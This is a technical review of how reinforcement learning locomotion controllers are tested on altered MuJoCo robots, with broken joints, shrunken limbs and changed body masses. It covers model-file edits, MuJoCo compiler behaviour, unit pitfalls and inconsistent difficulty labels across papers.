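# Testing reinforcement learning controllers on altered MuJoCo robots: broken joints, missing limbs and changed body mass

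## The three robots and what it means to alter them

A locomotion controller is a program that sets how hard each motor of a legged robot pushes, many times a second. Engineers can write this program by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which a computer finds it by trial and error. Learned controllers often work well on the robot they were trained on, but it is less clear how well they work on a slightly different one. This matters because real robots change when a joint seizes, part of a leg breaks off or a load makes the torso heavier. Researchers therefore alter the body of a standard simulated robot and measure how well the controller still drives it.

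Most of this work uses HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, three simple robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They are old by the standards of the field. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) traces the Hopper back to a 2011 paper. *RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) still uses all three in its experiments, along with a four-legged robot named Ant.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

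The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, set out in its standard form in *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024). At each step, the controller receives a state $s$ (here, the robot's joint angles and speeds) and picks an action $a$ (one command per motor). The simulator then produces the next state $s'$ and a number, the reward. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ describe how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. $P$ contains all of the robot's physics, including its weight, the length of its limbs and how far its joints bend. The controller has no direct access to $P$ and observes only what happens after each action.

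A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. For these robots it is a small neural network, and "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, that is, one run from start to finish. Training usually aims at a discounted version,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

in which a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for slightly less.

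Three training algorithms are common in these tests. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy to earn a high return while keeping its actions fairly random. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains a policy without randomness and judges each action by the lower of two learned estimates of future return to reduce overestimation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from new episodes collected with the current policy and limits how much each update can change that policy. SAC and TD3 can keep learning from previously recorded experience, which is useful when the robot has changed and new experience is scarce. SAC's preference for randomness already gives it some robustness, as Zouitine and colleagues point out, so it is a less neutral baseline than it may seem.

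### MuJoCo and its model files

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software, Roboti LLC developed it, and Google DeepMind bought it in October 2021 and opened the source code in May 2022.

The user describes a robot in a text file, in an XML format called MJCF. A *body* has mass and inertia, and gets its shape from one or more *geoms*. A typical limb is a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), which the file defines by two end points and a radius. A *joint* lets a body move relative to its parent; without one, the body is rigidly attached. An *actuator*, or motor, turns a command into a force on a joint.

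A MuJoCo model nests the foot inside the lower leg, the lower leg inside the thigh and the thigh inside the torso, so a change high up the leg affects everything below it. A single body can also have several joints. Google DeepMind gives the example of two sliding joints and a hinge, which together let a body move in a plane. The torsos of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d work this way, so they can move forward and back, rise and drop, and pitch, but they cannot topple sideways. This makes the robots much easier to control than a real legged machine.

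Before a simulation starts, MuJoCo compiles the text file into a set of constants. It keeps everything that varies over time (positions, speeds, forces) in a separate structure. Altering a robot means changing some of the constants, but some of them depend on others. If the file gives no mass for a body, the compiler calculates one from the volume of its geoms, using the density of water by default, so resizing a limb normally changes its weight too.

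### HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d

Researchers usually get the robots from Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym library. The paper *Gymnasium* (2024) presents it as a common interface between training algorithms and test environments, with ready-made environments included. The *nominal robot* is the unaltered version distributed with Gym or Gymnasium.

HalfCheetah is a flat model of a cat with a rigid trunk and head, one back leg and one front leg. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation lists nine body parts and eight joints, of which only the six at the thighs, shins and feet have motors. The foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a one-legged robot with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. Walker2d adds a second leg, for a total of seven body parts, according to the foundation's *Walker2D* documentation. The table gives the default settings of the current version,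 v5.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Observations | 17 | 11 | 17 |
| Time between actions | 0.05 s | 0.008 s | 0.008 s |
| Reward per step | forward speed, minus 0.1 × sum of squared commands | 1 for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus 0.001 × sum of squared commands | same as Hopper |
| Episode ends early when | never | torso height falls to 0.7 or below, torso tilts by 0.2 radians or more, or another state value reaches ±100 | torso height leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0, torso tilts by more than 1 radian, or a state value stops being finite |
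| Full episode | 1,000 steps (50 s) | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 1,000 steps (8 s) |

The observations contain only positions and speeds. HalfCheetah has six motorised hinges and three degrees of freedom for its trunk, which gives nine positions and nine speeds. Gymnasium leaves out the horizontal position because it makes no difference to how the robot should run, so 17 numbers remain. None of them gives the weight of a body, the length of a limb or the limits of a joint, so a controller can detect damage only from the way the robot moves.

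The robots have similar reward rules, but a moderate fault tends to reduce speed on HalfCheetah and shorten the episode on Hopper. Almost all of HalfCheetah's reward comes from speed. If it lands on its back, the episode still runs to step 1,000, but the robot gets roughly no reward, or a negative reward if it slides backwards or thrashes (full commands on all six motors carry a penalty of 0.6 per step). A Hopper also gets a point per step for being upright. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for it, which works out at 1,000 points for staying up and an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second. A Hopper that moves at this speed but falls after 100 steps has a return of about 380, a tenth of the threshold, even though nothing was wrong with its gait until shortly before the fall. Walker2d has the same bonus but allows five times as much tilt, so it can recover from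 stumbles that would end a Hopper's episode.

These rules apply only to the Gym and Gymnasium robots. In the DeepMind Control Suite, another popular collection, the Hopper has an extra joint and a different reward, and its episodes do not end early.

### What counts as an alteration

Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, print the model-file lines that they edited. To break the back thigh joint of HalfCheetah they changed one line. Apart from the order of the attributes, it looks like this before and after the edit:

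```
<joint name="bthigh" type="hinge" range="-.52 1.05"
       stiffness="240" damping="6" axis="0 1 0" pos="0 0 0"/>

<joint name="bthigh" type="hinge" range="-.0052 .0105"
       stiffness="240" damping="6" axis="0 1 0" pos="0 0 0"/>
```

The two numbers after `range` are the joint's smallest and largest angles, in radians. The nominal thigh swings through about 90 degrees and the altered one through about 0.9 of a degree, so the hip is in effect locked. The motor still accepts commands, and the observation still includes the thigh's angle, which now barely changes. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the same numbers three years earlier, so this edit, an example of *range restriction*, has become something of a convention. Other experimenters set the motor's command to zero and let the joint swing loose (*torque masking*),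 resize a limb (a *morphology shift*) or change a body's mass.

What these edits have in common has a compact formal statement. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, a benchmark for this kind of transfer, write the nominal and the altered robot as two decision processes,

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{src}} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_{\text{src}}, r, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{M}_{\text{tar}} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_{\text{tar}}, r, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

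with the same set of states $\mathcal{S}$, set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, reward $r$, distribution of starting states $\rho_0$ and discount factor $\gamma$. Only the transition probabilities differ. That difference is a *dynamics shift*. The *source domain* is the version of the robot that supplies most of the training data, and the *target domain* is the version on which the controller earns its score. Usually the source is the nominal robot and the target is the altered one.

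Experimenters keep the states and actions the same so that a trained controller can still run on the altered robot. A HalfCheetah controller is a network with 17 inputs and six outputs. Deleting a foot from the model file, along with its joint and motor, would remove two observations and one action, and the old network would no longer fit the robot. Most "missing" limbs in these tests are therefore shrunken limbs. The HalfCheetah with "no thighs" in the experiments of Xu and colleagues has thighs of a different size, and Lyu and colleagues also resize limbs and torsos without changing the lists of states and actions.

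The condition on the reward needs more care. Lyu and colleagues treat $r(s,a)$ as identical in both domains, and so do Liu and Long. Taken literally this cannot be right for a running robot, because forward speed depends on where the robot ends up after the action. Won and colleagues make the correction: the two robots share the rule for scoring a transition, but the reward to expect from a given state and action can still differ. In symbols, the shared rule is $r(s,a,s')$, and the expected reward is

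$$\bar r_P(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\,r(s,a,s')\,\big],$$

which changes whenever $P$ does. Full torque on a seized thigh costs HalfCheetah the same control penalty as before and buys less forward motion. One consequence is that a lower return on an altered robot is not by itself evidence of a bad controller. Part of the loss may come from the controller's mistakes, and part from the damage, which can limit even the best possible controller for that body.

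The definition of a dynamics shift also covers changes that leave the robot's body intact. Lyu and colleagues include targets with gravity or friction between a tenth and five times the normal value.

### Coping, adjusting and relearning

Experiments on altered robots can all report a robot, an edit and a return but still measure different things, depending on how much experience the controller gets with the altered robot before its score counts.

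In a *zero-shot test* it gets none. The experimenter freezes the policy, puts it on the altered robot and records the return, so the test measures whether a fixed controller copes. Zouitine and colleagues reserve the word "robustness" for this ability to keep performing without further training, and contrast it with resilience. Their suite works with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, a range of physical parameters over which the controller should work, and the aim is the best worst case,

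$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi),$$

where $J_p(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the robot with physics $p$. A common way to prepare for such a test is *domain randomisation*, which means training on many randomly altered versions of the robot. It raises the average return over the set and can leave a weak spot at some particular alteration, since nothing in the average forces the worst case up. Training on altered robots does not stop the test from being zero-shot so long as the robot in the test is new to the controller, but the result then depends heavily on how closely the training variants resembled it.

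Other experiments test whether a controller can adjust. The observations don't report the damage directly, but they reflect its effects. If the controller commands a strong push from the thigh and the thigh's angle doesn't change, a short record of commands and movements is enough to suggest a seized joint. Some methods estimate the physical parameters from such a record, which is called system identification. Others use meta-learning, which trains a controller across many variants so that it can adapt to a new one quickly. In a *few-shot test*, the controller gets a small, stated number of trial episodes on the altered robot before scoring begins. Lyu and colleagues observe that adaptive methods often need a simulator that the experimenter can modify freely, or access to the whole range of training environments.

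Other experiments test whether old experience speeds up relearning. The controller trains on a small amount of data from the altered robot and plentiful data from the nominal one. In one of Lyu and colleagues' set-ups, the algorithm takes a million steps on the nominal robot and 100,000 on the altered one. In another, it cannot interact with the altered robot and has only a fixed recording of 5,000 transitions from it, equivalent to five full episodes, or 40 seconds of simulated time for the Hopper. Won and colleagues also use 5,000 transitions from the altered robot, alongside about a million from the nominal one. The altered-robot data is deliberately limited because, with enough of it, existing algorithms could learn a good policy from that data alone, and the test would no longer measure the value of the old experience.

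A high return therefore means different things in different experiments. If a Walker2d with a seized foot walks well after 100,000 steps of practice on that body, the old data may have helped it relearn, but the result does not show whether the original controller would have kept the robot upright in the first second after the joint failed.

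## Broken joints: masked motors, narrowed ranges and weakened motors

Experimenters can make a joint limp by masking its motor command, or nearly rigid by narrowing the range of angles it may take. A limp knee folds under load, while a nearly rigid one carries the load but no longer bends enough to clear the ground. Experimenters can also leave the joint free to move and scale or interrupt the command, which makes the motor weak or unreliable.

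These alterations act at different points between the controller and the limb. At each step the policy outputs a command $a_i$ for motor $i$, between −1 and 1. The simulator receives a command $u_i$, normally equal to $a_i$, and the motor turns it into a torque

$$\tau_i = g_i u_i,$$

where the constant $g_i$ sets the motor's strength. The torque moves the joint, whose angle should stay between a lower and an upper limit. Masking and weakening change the step from $a_i$ to $u_i$. Range restriction leaves the torque alone and moves the limits.

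### Limp joints

Masking a motor sets $u_i = 0$ whatever the policy commands. This takes a few lines of code between the policy and the simulator and doesn't change the model file. Gravity, the ground and the neighbouring limbs still move the joint, and the policy still receives correct readings of the joint's angle and speed.

How limp a joint becomes when its motor is masked depends on the robot. In the model-file line that Liu and Long edited, HalfCheetah's back thigh has a stiffness of 240 newton-metres per radian. Turning it 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its rest angle takes 24 newton-metres, roughly the effort of holding 2.4 kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm. The thigh keeps this stiffness when its motor is off. The joints of Hopper and Walker2d have no such spring and go limp, so the same mask is probably a milder fault on HalfCheetah's thigh than on those robots.

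The position of the mask in the code can also affect the score. HalfCheetah's control penalty subtracts 100 points over a full episode if the controller sends full commands to a dead motor, but it subtracts nothing for that motor if the experimenter zeroes the command before passing it to the environment. On the Hopper the difference is at most one point.

Masking a motor most closely resembles a cut cable, a dead motor driver or a sheared shaft. The match is best when the real limb can still swing. Many real joints have gearboxes that are hard to turn from the outside, so a joint without power may sag slowly or even hold its position.

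### Nearly rigid joints

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), Verma, Nair and colleagues define a jammed joint as one that cannot move however much torque its motor applies. They model a jam on the four-legged Ant by cutting the joint's range from 30 degrees either side of neutral to 0.1 degrees. They do the same to a six-legged robot whose joints normally swing 45 degrees each way.

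A joint with a narrowed range resembles a seized bearing only when the remaining range is tiny. Within whatever range remains, the joint has its usual friction and the motor has its usual strength. A joint with 18 degrees left swings freely until it hits a stop, much like a limb caught on a loose cable.

Which angles remain also matters. The Hopper's knee normally runs from −150 to 0 degrees, where 0 is a straight leg. Lyu and colleagues narrow this to between −30 and 0, which keeps the straight end of the range. A real knee can also seize half-bent, which would leave the robot with a shorter, crooked leg and a different point of balance. None of the narrowed ranges for Hopper and Walker2d in the table below tests this case, because they all include the straight position.

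### Weak and unreliable motors

Scaling multiplies the command by a constant, $u_i = k a_i$ with $0 < k < 1$, so the motor delivers the same fraction of every torque the policy commands. Clamping limits commands to some level $c$, which weakens only strong movements. MuJoCo can clamp the command, the motor's output force or the total motor force on the joint. Google DeepMind notes that for simple motors clamping the command is equivalent to clamping the motor's force, and that the two force clamps are equivalent when each motor drives one joint. The choice therefore makes no physical difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

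A controller can compensate for scaling as long as the motor has torque to spare. At $k = 0.5$, doubling the command restores the original torque, provided the original command was no more than half the maximum, but it also quadruples that motor's control penalty. If the original command was larger, the motor can't produce the full torque, and the controller can fail abruptly. For example, if a Hopper needs half of its knee motor's maximum torque to land without collapsing, it copes at $k = 0.6$ but falls at $k = 0.4$.

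Interruption multiplies the command by a switch, $u_{i,t} = b_t a_{i,t}$, where $b_t$ is 1 or 0 at step $t$. If half the commands get through, the average torque is the same as with $k = 0.5$, but the joint alternates between full strength and none. The time between actions is about six times as long on HalfCheetah as on the Hopper, so at the same rate of lost commands, each interruption lasts longer on HalfCheetah.

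A low battery or a worn motor resembles scaling. A driver that limits the current to protect a hot motor acts more like a clamp, and a loose connector or faulty data link causes interruptions.

### How MuJoCo enforces a joint limit

Range restriction relies on the simulator to stop the joint, but MuJoCo's joint limits are not absolute. MuJoCo handles joint limits and ground contacts in the same solver, which computes forces by solving an optimisation problem and allows soft constraints. Google DeepMind notes in its modelling guide that any configuration of the robot is therefore possible in principle. A joint limit resists movement like a very stiff rubber buffer but does not block it completely.

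Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, the documentation of another simulator with soft constraints, has a formula that shows the principle. Take one joint with inertia $I$ that has gone past its limit. Let $a_{\text{free}}$ be the acceleration it would have if there were no limit, $a_{\text{ref}}$ the acceleration that would bring it back, and $D$ the stiffness of the limit. The solver picks the acceleration $a$ that minimises

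$$\tfrac{1}{2} I (a - a_{\text{free}})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} D (a - a_{\text{ref}})^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{I\,a_{\text{free}} + D\,a_{\text{ref}}}{I + D},$$

a weighted average of what the motor would do and what the limit requires. When the joint comes to rest against the limit, $a = 0$ and the motor's torque $I a_{\text{free}}$ equals $-D a_{\text{ref}}$. The return acceleration $a_{\text{ref}}$ grows with the overshoot, so a stronger motor comes to rest further out. Only an infinitely large $D$ would hold the joint exactly at its limit. Genesis World explains the softness as deliberate, since it keeps the simulation stable at time steps that would make a hard constraint blow up.

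A strong motor can push a joint past a narrow limit, usually by a small angle. In HalfCheetah that angle is not negligible, because the broken back thigh has a range only 0.9 degrees wide, while the standard model file lets a joint limit's resistance build up over the first 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) of overshoot. Under full torque, the "locked" thigh can probably move further outside its range than inside it, though it is still nearly rigid compared with a healthy thigh.

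The softness of the joint limit also shows at the start of an episode. By default, Gymnasium starts each HalfCheetah joint at a random angle up to 0.1 radians either side of rest. The broken thigh's permitted range covers about 8 per cent of that spread, so the thigh starts outside it in roughly nine episodes in ten, and the limit then pushes it back in. To find out how far a joint actually moved, an experimenter has to record its angle during the run, because the model file gives only the permitted range.

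### Degrees and radians

According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the `angle` setting determines whether the numbers in a `range` attribute are in degrees, the default, or radians. HalfCheetah's file uses radians, and Hopper's and Walker2d's use degrees. The setting does not apply to some other attributes. For example, Google DeepMind says that `actrange`, which limits the internal state of some actuators, is always in radians.

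Mixing up these units makes it easy to alter a joint in the wrong way. Copying the Walker2d foot's limits of −9 and 9 into HalfCheetah's file lets the joint turn 9 radians, or 516 degrees, each way, which effectively removes the limit. Losing the `radian` setting from HalfCheetah's file is worse, because MuJoCo would then read the healthy thigh's range of −0.52 to 1.05 as degrees. The thigh could move only 1.57 degrees, not much more than the deliberately broken one, and the other leg joints would be locked in the same way. The simulation still runs in both cases, and the only symptom is a strange return.

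Written descriptions of the edits also contain errors, so the code is the safer guide. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give one narrowed Hopper foot joint a range of −30 to −30 degrees, but the line of code beneath has −30 to 30. They also describe a "head joint" as broken, but the joint edited in the code is `thigh_joint`, the hip between the torso and the thigh.

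### The ranges in use, and their labels

Many experimenters sort broken joints into levels such as "easy", "medium" and "hard". The table gives the joint ranges, in degrees, for each level in two sets of experiments. The HalfCheetah ranges were converted from radians.

| Joint | Nominal range | Lyu and colleagues: easy, medium, hard | Qiao and colleagues: easy, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah thigh | −30 to 60 | 80%, 50%, 20% of the range | back thigh: −3 to 6, −0.3 to 0.6 |
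| Hopper hip ("head joint") | −150 to 0 | unchanged | −15 to 0, −1.5 to 0 |
| Hopper knee ("leg joint") | −150 to 0 | −120 to 0, −75 to 0, −30 to 0 | unchanged |
| Hopper foot | ±45 | ±36, ±22.5, ±9 | ±30, ±10 |
| Walker2d foot | ±45 | ±36, ±22.5, ±9 | right foot: ±4.5, ±0.45 |
| Walker2d thigh | −150 to 0 | −120 to 0, −75 to 0, −30 to 0 | unchanged |

For HalfCheetah's thigh, the "hard" level of Lyu and colleagues leaves 18 degrees of movement, while the "easy" level of Qiao and colleagues leaves only 9. The labels conflict even though Jiafei Lyu and Chenjia Bai co-wrote both papers. At "medium", Qiao and colleagues keep 1 per cent of the range, the same edit as in the value-guided filtering work.

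Walker2d shows the same reversal, with Lyu and colleagues' "hard" level allowing 9 degrees either side and Qiao and colleagues' "easy" level only 4.5. However, the code of Lyu and colleagues narrows both feet at the hard level, while Qiao and colleagues narrow only the right one. In the Hopper, the "hard" range of −30 to 0 degrees is also wider than the "easy" range of −15 to 0, but the first applies to the knee and the second to the hip, although both joints have the same nominal range. The Hopper's foot does not fit the pattern, because both of Qiao and colleagues' settings, ±30 and ±10, are wider than the ±9 of Lyu and colleagues. However, Qiao and colleagues damage the hip and foot together, restricting two of the robot's three motorised joints, while Lyu and colleagues damage one type of joint at a time.

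Even within one line of research, the severity of joint restrictions varies between robots. The value-guided filtering experiments used the same ranges as Qiao and colleagues' "medium" setting for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but left the Hopper's hip only 0.15 degrees of movement and its foot 18 degrees each way. In Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, the "easy" setting keeps 80 per cent of a leg joint's range but only 50 per cent of the range of a robot hand's finger joint.

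The labels also refer to different robots. Lyu and colleagues use the broken robot as the target domain, while Qiao and colleagues use it as the source and the nominal robot as the target. *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2024) also uses the standard robots as the target and collects the extra data on altered ones. When the target robot is healthy, narrowing the source robot's joint range makes the source data less relevant to the test, but it cannot make the test robot harder to control.

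### Why a narrower range can be easier

Ranking the faults by how many degrees of joint motion remain, instead of by their labels, doesn't work either, even when the test uses the broken robot.

Narrowing a joint's range may have no effect if the gait doesn't use the lost angles, because a joint limit exerts no force until the joint reaches it. If a walking Walker2d keeps its foot joints within 8 degrees of neutral, limits of ±45, ±36 and ±9 degrees all produce the same motion and return. A limit of ±4.5 degrees would then be the first to have any effect. The effect depends on the overlap between the forbidden angles and the angles the gait uses, which varies between controllers trained on the same healthy robot.

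A tight limit, or a locked joint, can also help by acting as a brace. When the joint presses against its limit, the limit can hold up part of the robot's weight without any motor torque, and so without a control penalty. It can also hold more firmly than a motor whose torque has a maximum. The best controller for a narrow range can therefore beat the best one for a wide range, even though the second controller could keep to the same angles.

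When the Hopper's hip has 1.5 degrees of movement left, for example, the torso stays in line with the thigh almost by itself. With 15 degrees left, the motor has to keep it there, and the torso can rock between the two stops. The Hopper's tilt limit is about 11 degrees, so this rocking could end an episode. But the wider range also lets the hip swing the torso back upright when the leg is at a bad angle, which a locked hip can't do. It is unclear from the geometry alone which effect is larger.

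The number of damaged limbs also complicates the ranking. A Walker2d with both feet limited to ±9 degrees has no fully working ankle, but it may be able to keep a symmetrical gait because its legs still match. A Walker2d with only its right foot limited to ±0.45 degrees has a far more severe fault, but it could rely mostly on its healthy left ankle.

A controller trained only on the healthy robot times its pushes for a joint that moves, so the robot may lose its balance when the joint does not move. After retraining on the altered robot, the controller can learn to use that joint for support. One fair measure of difficulty is therefore the return of a controller fully trained on each altered robot. Lyu and colleagues provide this expert return for every task in their benchmark. Comparing the returns across levels would show whether "hard" is harder than "easy", at least for a controller that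 has had time to relearn.

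## Changed body mass: which part, by how much, and what else changes

Changing a robot's mass leaves every joint and motor working but makes the robot heavier, lighter or differently balanced, as happens when a real robot picks up a load. Experimenters can vary the mass smoothly, and any positive value gives a physically possible robot. Other ways of altering the physics can produce impossible results. In early experiments for *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a neural network used to find difficult physics for a pole balanced on a cart produced a world where the pole's angle changed while its angular velocity did not. Changing the simulator's own parameters, such as masses, prevents such results.

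A description such as "torso mass increased by half" can mean a robot that weighs a fifth more than before or one that weighs the same, depending on the robot and on when the experimenter makes the change.

### From shape and density to mass

The model files of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d contain no masses. MuJoCo's compiler calculates them from the geoms. For a capsule of density $\rho$ and radius $r$, with a distance $L$ between its end points, the mass is

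$$m = \rho\left(\pi r^2 L + \tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3\right),$$

which adds a cylinder to the two half-spheres at its ends. The copy of the Hopper's file on the web page *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) gives the torso a radius of 0.05 metres and end points 0.4 metres apart. At the default density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the cylinder weighs 3.14 kg and the ends 0.52 kg, for a total of 3.67 kg.

However, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the Hopper's torso a mass of 3.53 kg, as do Zouitine and colleagues. The difference arises because MuJoCo's compiler used to replace each capsule with a plain cylinder that extended past each end point by half the radius (*Changelog*, 2022). For the Hopper's torso, this cylinder is 0.45 metres long and has a mass of 3.53 kg. Version 2.1.1, released on 16 December 2021, made the calculation exact. The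 release notes class this as a minor breaking change because the same model file now produces slightly different motion.

| Hopper part | Mass before version 2.1.1 | Mass since |
|---|---|---|
| Torso | 3.53 kg | 3.67 kg |
| Thigh | 3.93 kg | 4.06 kg |
| Lower leg | 2.71 kg | 2.78 kg |
| Foot | 5.09 kg | 5.32 kg |
| Whole robot | 15.3 kg | 15.8 kg |

The error is small compared with the changes experimenters make on purpose, but code that "restores" the torso to 3.53 kg on a current version leaves it about 4 per cent too light. The table also shows that the foot is the Hopper's heaviest part and that doubling the torso's mass makes the whole robot only 23 per cent heavier.

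To change a body's mass in the standard HalfCheetah or Hopper file, an experimenter has to edit the density, mass or size of the body's geoms. MJCF also has an `inertial` entry for stating a body's mass directly, but both files set `inertiafromgeom` to `true`. According to MuJoCo's reference manual, this setting makes the compiler ignore `inertial` entries and calculate mass from the geoms.

### HalfCheetah's fixed total

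HalfCheetah's file has another compiler setting, `settotalmass="14"`. The compiler works out each mass from shape and density, then multiplies them all by one factor so that the robot's total mass is 14 kg. It does this scaling after every other operation that affects mass.

The torso mass of 6.36 kg published by Pinto and colleagues confirms that the robot's total mass is fixed at 14 kg. The torso and head form a single body in the simulator and make up 45.4 per cent of the robot's volume under the old cylinder approximation, and 45.4 per cent of 14 kg is 6.36 kg. Without the fixed total, they would weigh 9.25 kg. With the total still fixed, the exact volume calculation now gives 6.25 kg.

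Because of the fixed total, making one part denser in the file makes all the others lighter. If the torso and head supply a fraction $s$ of the original mass and their density rises by a factor $k$, their new mass is

$$m_{\text{torso}} = 14 \times \frac{ks}{ks + (1 - s)} \text{ kg},$$

and the legs share what remains. With $s = 0.446$, the current value, doubling the density gives 8.64 kg instead of 12.5. The legs lose nearly a third of their weight, although nobody edited them. A change of shape has the same side effect. Doubling the length of the back thigh's capsule takes about half a kilogram off the torso.

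Compiler settings have no effect once the model is built. Overwriting the torso's mass after loading the standard robot therefore changes the robot's total mass but leaves the masses of the other parts unchanged. A separate MuJoCo function, `mj_setTotalmass`, can rescale the loaded robot's total mass. The table compares the two methods, using current masses.

| Edit to HalfCheetah | Torso and head | Legs | Whole robot |
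|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 kg | 7.75 kg | 14.00 kg |
| Torso and head density doubled in the file | 8.64 kg | 5.36 kg | 14.00 kg |
| Torso and head mass doubled after loading | 12.50 kg | 7.75 kg | 20.25 kg |
| All densities doubled in the file | 6.25 kg | 7.75 kg | 14.00 kg |
| All masses doubled after loading | 12.50 kg | 15.50 kg | 28.00 kg |

Doubling every density in the file does nothing at all. A controller would appear perfectly robust to it.

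When a model file fixes the robot's total mass, the range of torso masses tested can be narrower than the published range. *MBDP* (2021), which tests a method that plans with a learned model of the robot, describes editing the model files to multiply the torso's mass by 0.5 to 1.5. On the Hopper, the torso's mass does vary by that much. On HalfCheetah, unless the experimenters also removed the fixed total, the torso and head would have weighed between about 4.1 and 7.8 kg, or 65 to 122 per cent of normal, and the legs would have become heavier as the torso became lighter.

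*Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (2020) switches HalfCheetah's "torso mass" between 14 and 34 in an experiment meant to imitate a delivery robot. These numbers may be the mass of the whole robot, which is normally 14. In that case, every part becomes 2.4 times as heavy at the higher setting. If they are torso masses, even the lower setting is more than twice the torso's normal mass.

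### What extra mass does to the robot

Scaling the whole robot is the easiest case to analyse. The equation of motion for a legged robot is

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q, \dot q) = \tau + J^\top f,$$

where $q$ holds the positions and joint angles, $M$ is the mass matrix, $h$ collects gravity and the effects of speed, $\tau$ is the motor torque and $J^\top f$ is the effect of the ground's contact forces $f$. Multiplying every mass by $\lambda$ multiplies both terms on the left by $\lambda$. Dividing the equation by $\lambda$ then gives back the original robot, with torques of $\tau/\lambda$. A robot twice as heavy therefore moves like the nominal one with all its motors at half strength.

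The match is not exact, because joint springs, joint damping and armature don't grow with the robot. (Armature is extra inertia that a model attaches to a joint, usually to represent the spinning parts of a motor.)

The motors stay the same strength when the robot's mass increases. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) uses the unmodified Gym HalfCheetah, whose model sets the gear ratios that turn commands into torques independently of its weight. At 1.5 times the mass, each motor has two-thirds as much torque per kilogram.

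Song, Mavalankar and colleagues (2020) ran HalfCheetah at exactly this mass in *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation*. The robot ran poorly under its original controller, but their adaptive method recovered a gait close to the old one. The method learns how the heavier robot responds and picks actions that reproduce the original robot's movements. Their theory assumes that for every action on the original robot, some action on the altered robot leads to nearly the same next state. This holds for a uniformly heavier robot, or one with weakened motors, only while the motors have torque to spare. Here, that means the original command must be below roughly two-thirds of the maximum.

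Changing the mass of one part affects the robot's balance as well as its weight. When the Hopper stands straight, its centre of mass is about 0.60 metres above the ground. Doubling the torso's mass raises the centre of mass to 0.72 metres, and reducing it to 0.1 kg lowers the centre of mass to 0.41 metres. Extra mass in the foot lowers the centre of mass but makes the leg harder to swing forward. A light torso is easier to carry but gives the hip motor less to push against, so a torque that used to swing the leg may tip the torso past its tilt limit.

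That last effect depends on rotational inertia, which MuJoCo stores separately from mass. Changing a body's density scales both, but code that overwrites only the mass leaves the inertia unchanged. Zouitine and colleagues list masses and friction among the parameters their suite can modify, but no inertias. If the inertia stays at its nominal value, a 0.1 kg Hopper torso is as hard to turn as a thin rod of the same mass nearly three metres long.

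A heavier robot presses harder on the ground, and the maximum friction force grows in proportion, so a uniformly heavier robot is no more likely to slip at a given acceleration. Its contacts may be softer, however. MuJoCo normally sets a contact's softness using an estimate of how strongly the touching bodies resist acceleration, which it computes when it builds the model. If code later raises a mass without recomputing the stored constants, the contact softness is still based on the lighter robot, and the heavier one sinks a little further into the ground.

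### Do the test ranges surround the nominal robot?

RRLS, the robustness suite by Zouitine and colleagues, covers robots lighter and heavier than the one the controller was trained on, but unevenly. It sets masses directly in the loaded simulator, so HalfCheetah's fixed total mass doesn't affect them. The table lists the mass ranges from its largest uncertainty sets, which also vary friction. The last column gives the share of each range below the listed nominal mass.

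| Part | Nominal mass as listed | Range | Lighter than nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah torso | 6.36 kg | 0.1 to 7.0 kg | 91% |
| HalfCheetah back thigh | 1.53 kg | 0.1 to 3.0 kg | 49% |
| Hopper torso | 3.53 kg | 0.1 to 3.0 kg | 100% |
| Hopper thigh | 3.93 kg | 0.1 to 4.0 kg | 98% |
| Walker2d torso | 3.53 kg | 0.1 to 5.0 kg | 70% |
| Walker2d thigh | 3.93 kg | 0.1 to 6.0 kg | 65% |

The Hopper's uncertainty set does not include the nominal robot, because even the heaviest torso in the range is 15 per cent lighter than the listed one. With the exact capsule masses of current MuJoCo versions, the nominal thigh (4.06 kg) also falls just outside its range. A controller can therefore get a good worst-case score on this Hopper without being tested with extra weight.

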